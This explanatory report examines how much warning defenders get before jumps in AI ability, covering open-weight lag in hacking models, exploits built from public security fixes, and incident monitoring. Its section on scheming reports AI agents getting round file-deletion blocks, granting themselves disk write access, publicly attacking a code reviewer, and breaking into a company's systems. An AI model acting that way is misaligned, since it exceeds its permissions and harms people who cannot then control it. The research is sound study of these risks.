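| 6 months | Shortest in 2025 | 183 days | 169 days | +14 days |
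| 10 months | Longest in 2025 | 304 days | 169 days | +135 days |

With any of the lags AISI measured in 2025, the hospital would have finished installing updates in time. With the shorter, four-month lag from 2026, it would be almost seven weeks late. The hospital can't change how fast Moonshot or Z.ai works, but it can install updates faster. If it took 30 days instead of 90, its net warning at the same lag would be +13 days.

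The closing date may be somewhat later than the open-weight release, because attackers also need time to organise. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. The hospital can't really count on those extra weeks, since attackers seldom announce which model they used, and even with them it would finish about a week late in the four-month case.

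Some defenders can start earlier than others. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how much this work changed in a few months, as the models improved and Mozilla's engineers got better at directing them. A hospital without access learned of the risk when the model was announced, but had to wait for its suppliers to find and fix the flaws.

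Developers of open-weight models have also started to give a little notice before they release the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers 11 days before the planned release of the weights, and the British and American testers published their first results during that time. Two weeks is enough to rush out an update that is already finished, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs 90 days to install one.

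### When the fix gives the flaw away

The calculation assumes that each repair makes the hospital safer as soon as the software's maker has written it. But makers of open-source software often publish the repaired code before they ship the update. An attacker can read the repair, work out what was wrong and attack anyone who still has the old version. Security researchers call the time between the published fix and the update the patch gap.

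Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how long attackers would need. They gave GLM-5.3 the public code changes for six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and up to 48 hours for each attack. It succeeded against all six, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent over $100,000 on research and preparation.

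If the attack is ready two days after the fix becomes public and the update takes the median 19 days, the net warning for shipping the fix in time is −17 days. Firefox now issues updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next update, a fix published just after an update would wait seven days, so the net warning would be −5 days. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the main release faster.

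Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update. This made sense when few attackers had the expertise to reconstruct a bug from its fix, but it protects people much less if a $1,000 run can do it.

Two details make the result less alarming. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make further attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although the team spent about as much on them. So how much time defenders have depends on the program as well as the model. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

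Keeping source code private may not protect software for long either. In its study, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 updates to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight complete attacks from them. If open-weight models catch up in this ability too, the 90 days between an update's release and its installation will be the most dangerous part of the hospital's schedule.

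### What could shorten the lag without anyone noticing?

Every estimate so far compares the release dates of published models. An attacker who steals the weights of a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one, and may have the ability before the public release. The theft wouldn't show up in these comparisons unless the thief published the weights. The developer might notice it, but a hospital would keep planning for a four-month lag even though at least one group of attackers already had the ability.

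Distillation, or training a model on a closed model's answers, is easier than theft of the model itself because it needs only ordinary access and many questions. It is also harder to define as theft. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign developers of unauthorised distillation of American models, but said that the copies did not match the originals' full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied a day later that the copies had fallen short a few months earlier but no longer always did, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

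A closed model's developer may be able to spot distillation in its usage records. Outsiders usually find out only when the resulting model appears, so they get no warning before the harm. Restricting access should slow distillation by limiting who can collect the model's answers to train on, but it doesn't stop a rival from developing the same ability independently. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

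The lag can also shrink after an open-weight model is released. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Letting a model run longer can make a larger difference. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. In the same study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex a 10-million-token budget for tasks it had failed raised its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

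That result is for a closed model, but open models are cheaper to run for a long time, and their users can modify them freely. An attacker might therefore get the hacking ability expected of a later model from one they have already downloaded. Testers could retest older open-weight models whenever better tools appear, to find out when those models gain abilities they didn't show at release.

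## How much warning did past jumps in ability give?

Defenders can start preparing before a release because forecasts, test scores and developers' statements can appear months or years earlier. We have enough dates to measure the lead time in four past cases: hacking in April 2026, mathematics in 2025 and 2026, the biology thresholds of 2025, and the long wait between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

This section looks for the same kinds of signal in each of four cases: forecasts, benchmark results, developers' warnings, public releases, and the first reported harm or use. This consistency gives some protection against the hindsight problem that Boettiger and Hastings describe. The four cases can show how early these signals came, but not how often similar signals appeared without a jump in ability following.

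### Hacking in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major software and write working attacks on them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not release the model to the public but gave access to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations to repair their own systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI counts the two models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

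Earlier tests had shown the ability growing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely do beginners' tasks, and that no model completed an expert-level task until April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, publicly available since February, had completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps.

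The direction was clear, but trend lines predicted the jump too late. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounted for it. Both new models still far exceeded that faster trend. Most defenders could not have used the February estimate because it was internal.

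Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Someone extrapolating that trend would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities around November 2026, and perhaps not until May 2027. Nobody could have calculated exactly this trend in advance, because some of the benchmarks came out after April.

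Anthropic's staff knew first. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use. Internal use began on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), six weeks before the announcement. Some partners had the model for several of those weeks. Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks, before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

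The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". This gave the public 12 days more notice than Anthropic had intended. Investors acted on it, and shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 per cent, as Nolan reported in a second article on 7 April.

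| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI classifies GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" in cybersecurity | −61 |
| 24 February | Anthropic staff start using Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 26 March | Leak reveals the model to the public | −12 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | +16 |
| 12 May | First report of an AI-built attack on an unknown flaw | +35 |
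| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor for general use, with safeguards | +63 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | +143 |

Early notice was not much use without access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA still could not use it, although the National Security Agency could. The White House had been discussing terms for other agencies since at least 16 April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) still described CISA's access as imminent. CISA, which had also lost more than a third of its staff, could warn hospitals and power companies in early April but had to wait about two months for the tool that would show them what to repair.

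The earliest warning from a developer was public and came in February. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI put in its "high" category for cybersecurity. In the same week, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 could find previously unknown flaws in working software. An official could have recognised these as warnings at the time, though neither company said that a much bigger jump was two months away.

If the deadline is the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the hospital whose repairs take 169 days finishes in time only if it starts at OpenAI's February classification. Its net warning is +35 days from the classification, −14 days from the leak and −26 days from the announcement. This deadline applies to criminals who need help writing an exploit. The deadline for complete attacks on a network is later, because Barry found GLM-5.3 level only with closed models from six to seven months before it.

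Software makers probably could have started finding flaws in February. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance at building attacks that use flaws, but perhaps not much of an advance at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. The security company AISLE showed that much smaller models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had presented, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

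However, after the model's release, 21 large organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so more searching may explain much of the rise. If so, a similar budget spent on February's models would have found many of the same flaws two months sooner.

Formal thresholds gave uneven warning. OpenAI's category triggered in February, but Anthropic says its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone tracking only Anthropic's official thresholds would have had no warning. A rule tied to public release could also miss such a model. SecurityWeek describes a US order that lets developers volunteer their most advanced systems for government testing for up to a month before public release, but Mythos Preview was never publicly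 released.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards 16 days after Anthropic had called a similar ability too dangerous for general use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners had early access. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones", an attack on a simulated network, in three of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview in AISI's first test. The equal result made Anthropic's caution look exaggerated because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic's partners received finished the attack in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before.

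In June, Anthropic released a more capable successor in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone and blocked dangerous cybersecurity and biology tasks. Mythos 5, which didn't have those blocks, went to a small number of trusted partners.

#### Was the warning right?

The first reported attack of the kind Anthropic feared was probably built without Mythos Preview. On 12 May, OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) recorded that hackers had used AI to build an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attack let them bypass two-factor authentication, and defenders stopped it before mass use, according to Computing's *Criminals have already used AI to create a zero-day exploit*. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google thought the hackers were unlikely to have used Mythos.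 If Google is right, some attackers could already build such an attack with models that were easier to get.

State-backed hackers were also using AI before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In November 2025, almost five months before the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous hacking against several government bodies in an Asian country.

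Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October and argued that the fears about open models and cyber risks had been wrong. Lambert thought an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster. After a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but was "nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word.

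September was quiet, but one month was too short a trial because attacks take time to organise and notice. October's flaws are not good evidence against open models either, because the researchers who reported the PHP flaws had used closed models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws do show that defenders needed to patch much faster, which was the practical point of Anthropic's warning.

### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

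Forecasters started to put odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than three years before it happened, and most thought it unlikely. The Olympiad is a contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI about an 8 per cent chance of gold by the end of 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent.

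Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a large tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of gold by 2025 and expected it in 2035. AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent and expected it in 2030. AI reached gold in July 2025, so the specialists' date was about five years late and the superforecasters' about ten.

Outcomes with an 8 per cent chance sometimes happen, so the miss doesn't prove that Christiano reasoned badly. But by mid-2022 there was a clear sign that forecasters were underestimating progress in mathematics. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had asked forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022 and about 50 per cent in 2025. The score reached 50 per cent on 30 June 2022, three years early, while the Forecasting Research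 Institute's tournament was still running. Someone who responded by making every other mathematics forecast three years earlier would still have predicted the olympiad result too late, though by much less.

The clearest sign that AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad came a year earlier. On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points when gold required 29. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on one of them, whereas students have nine hours for all six. These were reasons for doubt, but a forecaster in August 2024 only had to expect one more point to predict gold.

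Then the public evidence was misleading. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave the 2025 problems to the best models available. The highest scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 of 42 points, which is not enough for a bronze medal. Within days, on 19 July, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35, enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Bengio and colleagues list the result among the year's main developments. OpenAI added that it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months, so anyone who tested only released models would have missed the jump, even on the same exam.

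On 27 November 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that also reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems.

AI progressed from solving olympiad problems to solving research problems in a short time. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that AI had solved one of the problems left by Paul Erdős more or less by itself. Several better-known problems followed during the year. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that olympiad success would lead quickly to research success, because olympiad problems have known answers and a gifted teenager can solve them in an afternoon, while research problems can defeat professionals for decades.

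On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

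The Yang–Mills proof came 15 months after olympiad gold and between nine and ten months after the Erdős result. The Erdős result was the better signal because it came from research. It was also easier to dismiss, since Erdős left hundreds of problems and some were still open mainly because nobody had spent much time on them.

Experienced observers were slow to act on these signs. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

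This was 18 days after the Yang–Mills proof but almost 16 months after olympiad gold. Patel had a respectable argument for waiting. In 2025 Patel had argued that the main obstacle was models' inability to learn on the job as people do, which an olympiad doesn't test. But this kind of argument can be used to dismiss every partial result until the full one arrives. If a government needs a year to amend a law and first waits for proof strong enough to change a sceptic's mind, it will have lost most of its warning time before it starts.

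### The biology thresholds of 2025

In the biology case, the developers both gave the warning and made the decision it concerned. On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could bring a substantial biological risk within two to three years. That autumn and winter, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a threshold at which they would require stronger safeguards. In February 2025, a day apart, both said they might soon need those safeguards.

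| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its threshold | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 |
| Says it may soon reach it | 24 February 2025 | 25 February 2025, and again on 18 June |
| Activates stronger safeguards | 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4 | 17 July 2025, for ChatGPT agent |
| From February warning to activation | 87 days | 142 days |
| From published threshold to activation | 20 months | 19 months |

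Amodei's forecast was good. Anthropic acted 22 months after his testimony and OpenAI almost 24 months after, at the early edge of the forecast range. The forecast was also the first of the five kinds of signal to appear, and it was available to anyone who followed the hearing. It was less clear in 2023 whether to trust it, because Amodei ran a company that had just released its second model and had plenty of reasons to make AI sound powerful.

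The companies' forecasts were easier to get right than they look. Neither company had shown that its model had crossed the threshold, and both acted because they could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers' releases that year in the same terms. A company that expects to need safeguards, prepares them and then switches them on out of caution has made its own forecast come true. That is a good way to run a safety policy, but it doesn't show how accurately developers predict an ability that somebody else measures.

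The 87 days seem to have been enough for Anthropic because the work had started before February 2025. The company had known for 20 months roughly what it would have to build. An outside body that first heard of the issue in February would have had to start from nothing with three to five months to act, which is seven to nine months less than it takes to amend a law.

### Thirty months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

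GPT-3 is the opposite case, with plenty of notice and little response. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, came out on 28 May 2020. It showed that a single model could write news articles that people struggled to tell from real ones, and it discussed misuse such as disinformation and spam. ChatGPT followed 30 months later, on 30 November 2022.

There were even earlier signs. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, because of the risk of misuse. Many researchers thought this was publicity, and nothing dramatic followed when the company released the full model that November. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which showed that a language model's errors at predicting text fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. From these laws, people could be fairly confident that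 a better model was possible, but they could not predict what it would be able to do.

Misuse, or at least deception, appeared quickly. In the summer of 2020, a student used GPT-3 to write a blog whose first post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. In October, a bot running on GPT-3 posted on Reddit for about a week before people worked out what it was. In May 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which reported that a few short messages by GPT-3 could sharply change readers' stated opinions on foreign policy.

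Developers could sign up for GPT-3 without a waiting list from November 2021. OpenAI staff later told MIT Technology Review that the basic models behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for almost a year before it launched. Most of ChatGPT's ability was therefore already on sale. ChatGPT added a free chat window and training that made the model easier to talk to.

Governments reacted to the number of users. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, four months after ChatGPT's launch and 34 months after the GPT-3 paper. The American executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summit came that autumn. A few officials had acted sooner. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but EU member states began discussing such rules in November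 2021 and agreed on a version on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT appeared.

If the harm is mass misuse of chatbots and the response is an amendment that takes a year, the GPT-3 paper gave a net warning of about +18 months, so lack of time does not explain why no amendment passed. For a new law at the AI Act's speed, which took 45 months to reach its first bans, the net warning was −15 months. This case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow adoption better than the other three do, because the ability did little harm until a product brought it to a very large public. Open-weight models were also slow to arrive. BLOOM, the first freely downloadable model of about GPT-3's size, came out in July 2022, 25 months after the paper.

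### Which signal came first?

For each case, the table gives the number of months before or after one event. The four events are the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's olympiad gold, the activation of biology safeguards and the launch of ChatGPT. Ranges run from the earliest to the latest signal of each kind.

| Signal | Hacking, April 2026 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Biology safeguards, May and July 2025 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
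|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or trend line | 1–5 before, but too slow | 33–41 before, at odds of 2–16% | 22–24 before, about right | 34 before, with no specific abilities |
| Partial result from an earlier model | 2–12 before | 12–37 before | 3–5 before | 10–30 before |
| Developer's warning | Under 1 to 2 before | None of danger | 1–5 before | 30–45 before |
| Public release of similar ability | ½–2 after | 4 after, as open weights | Same day | 12–30 before, to developers |
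| First reported harm or use | 5 before to 1 after | 6–16 after, in research | None needed for the decision | 26–28 before |

No kind of signal came first every time. The first signal was a partial result in hacking, a forecast in mathematics and biology, and a developer's warning before ChatGPT. Coming first did not by itself make a signal very useful, since the olympiad forecasts were early but mostly wrong, and the warning about GPT-2 looked like a false alarm for years.

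Partial results have the best record of giving warning. In every case, an earlier model had done a weaker version of the same thing at least two months before the jump, and in hacking and mathematics the clearest example came about a year before. Partial results, such as the silver medal in 2024, were also easier to interpret than forecasts because people could look at what the model had done.

Partial results don't show how soon a jump in ability will follow. The gap was a year between the first expert-level hacking task and Mythos Preview, 15 months between olympiad gold and the Yang–Mills proof, and 30 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Sometimes no partial results appear first, as in robotics before the sudden gains of autumn 2026. Nobody has counted how many partial results were followed by a long stall, so the false-alarm rate could be high.

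Developers' specific warnings are clearer but usually come later. In hacking and biology they came between 12 days and five months ahead, which is enough time for safeguards and urgent software repairs. In all four cases, public release came too late to be the first sign, and in two of them unreleased models had already made the jump.

How much warning a partial result gives also depends on who learns of it and when. AISI saw a model complete an expert-level hacking task in April 2025, 16 months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the British government had begun a year-long amendment then, its net warning would have been about +4 months. AISI published the result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. A legislature that first learned of it there and began the same amendment would have finished almost four months after the weights came out.

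## Do recorded incidents predict larger harms?

An incident record shows that AI has already caused some harm, usually a small one. People watch these records in the hope that small harms come before large ones. The records can give warning only if the harm recurs and someone can tell from them that it is growing.

### Who collects incidents, and how?

The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Its early entries came largely from a research assistant who ran keyword searches on Google and read the relevant links in the top three pages of results. The database therefore describes its contents as "public incidents", meaning those the popular or research press has covered.

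The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that picks out news events involving an AI incident or a hazard, which is a danger that has not yet caused harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In early October 2026, the OECD listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards.

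MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so it can't independently confirm a trend in that database. The severity ratings are also not very reliable. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers agreed so little that this is weak evidence of the models' accuracy.

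Companies add very little to these records themselves, so officials depend mostly on journalists to learn about AI harms. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with the financial filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents, and half involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed to investors before the incident or in its next filing.

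### Why is a rising count hard to interpret?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things. Their point amounts to this formula:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get reported

Suppose that in one year people use a product twice as much, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists become 50 per cent more likely to cover an accident. The number of recorded incidents rises by half, although the product is safer and total harm has not changed.

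The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton's later roundup). That is a 37 per cent increase in six months, and any of the three factors could explain it. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Press interest also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of the total, some are shrinking, and others come and go.

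The choice of what to count can matter even more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Of the 12, six were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three described larger groups of users. Counting only the entries about individuals gives a threefold rise. Counting the conversations each entry describes gives a 2025 total of between 10,000 and 110,000, a rise of several thousandfold.

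To address this, they propose estimating use and harm separately and comparing the trends. If use and harm per use are both rising, they call the problem "escalating" and recommend urgent action. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, existing safeguards may be working. They also allow the answer "unclassifiable", which is likely to be common because companies rarely publish how many people use a product for a particular purpose.

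News reports also over-represent sudden, dramatic events and those covered in English. Newspapers will probably report a death that a chatbot contributed to, but may never report a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants.

### Can methods from epidemic surveillance help?

Health agencies have long had to act on late and incomplete case counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI. It aims to place each type of harm in one of six phases: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with controls, and rare with controls. A regulator might only monitor a rare harm but order investigations of a rapidly expanding one.

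The method has four inputs: incident reports, a measure of how much people use the technology, the usual delay between an incident and its report, and Google search data as a measure of public attention. The delay matters because recent months always look too quiet. The standard correction is:

corrected count = recorded count / share of reports that should have arrived by now

If 60 per cent of reports normally arrive within a month, three recorded incidents from last month suggest an eventual total of five. For driverless cars, the average delay was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pushed up the average. The correction can only account for reports that will eventually arrive, not for incidents that no journalist ever covers.

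#### The test against California's records

Driverless cars offered a rare chance to check the method because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these official records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

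The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers then assigned a phase to every month, once from the news-based data and once from the official data. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

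kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. In plainer terms, the phases matched in 13 of 85 months, and luck would have produced about eight matches. (The paper gives the figure of 85 months, but its dates span only 74.)

In 46 of the months the phases could not match, because the database had no incidents while California had at least one collision every month. In the remaining 39 months they matched 13 times, which is better but still poor. The two sources also cover different events, since the state records minor bumps that no newspaper would report, and the database includes incidents outside California. The result is therefore strong evidence that news counts are a bad substitute for official collision records, but weaker evidence that they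 miss the serious accidents.

News counts can raise a false alarm when danger is falling. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions then fell to almost zero in the official data, but the news-based risk measure rose because the press was covering the suspension.

#### What did expert reading recover?

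Abraham and colleagues next read the incident reports instead of running statistics on the counts. They left out Teslas, which had human supervision, and concentrated on California, where nearly all real deployment was. Three events stood out: the first incident involving Waymo, Google's sister company, in February 2016; Cruise's arrival, visible from a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's exit in October 2023. In the conference version of their paper, they conclude that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

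This is plausible, since a person who knows the industry can distinguish the effect of a company's arrival from chance. But the readers were the researchers themselves, and the paper describes no independent panel that worked without seeing the official data. The events they picked out also came late, six months and two months after the nearest breaks in California's collision series, which were in December 2021 and August 2023. And they found changes in how many cars were on the road, rather than in how dangerous each car was.

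Even so, the practical advice seems right. A ministry would do better to pay a few people to read incident reports than to track how many there are, and better still to require companies to report incidents, as California did.

### Are public posts a faster source?

News-based databases are particularly bad at capturing deceptive behaviour by AI systems, which is often technical and rarely injures anyone. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead looked for such behaviour in posts on the social network X. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction.

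The study searched for posts that mentioned AI and some kind of trouble and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and a better model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9. Posts that scored at least 5 counted as credible. That score required clear evidence that a mundane explanation did not fit better.

| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
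|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The number of recorded incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI 1.3-fold, so more posting about AI doesn't explain the whole increase. Examples include coding agents that got around a block on deleting files and one that gave itself permission to write to a disk it was only supposed to read. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

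The fivefold rise in recorded incidents over five months does not show that AI systems became five times as deceptive. Several popular agent products came out during the study, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figures on how many people used them. If the number of agents in use also grew fivefold, the rate of incidents per agent did not change. Users of X are also more technical than most people, screenshots are easy to fake, and companies often forbid staff to share what happens on their systems. Most of the incidents were marginal, since 516 of the 698 scored exactly 5.

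Scheming is also hard to distinguish from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt. In a check on 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other. This shows the scoring is fairly consistent, but both the model and the reviewers can still misread an agent's motives.

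The method's main advantage is speed, since posts appear within minutes and a database entry can take months. This study shows that early notice is possible, but it gave none itself because it analysed the posts afterwards. Its best evidence of a leading signal is that agents were getting around restrictions on their users' machines by March 2026, four months before Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. The same posts described many other kinds of misbehaviour that no larger incident has followed, so this match calls for the same caution as any other found in hindsight.

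### How early did the record show sexual deepfakes?

Incident records can give warning of harms that recur, because early reports can protect later victims, as in the Grok case. The longer history of sexual deepfakes shows how much warning time such reports can give.

In December 2017, Vice reported that a Reddit user was putting famous actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds, including fraud, from 2017 to 2025. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, they found that the risk rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023.

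| Date | Event | Months since first reports |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Vice reports sexual deepfakes | 0 |
| July 2019 | A Virginia law against sharing them takes effect | 19 |
| August 2020 | TikTok adopts a deepfake policy | 32 |
| March 2022 | Adjusted risk rises and stays high | 51 |
| 2023 | Recorded incidents surge | 61–72 |
| August 2024 | San Francisco sues 16 deepfake pornography websites | 80 |
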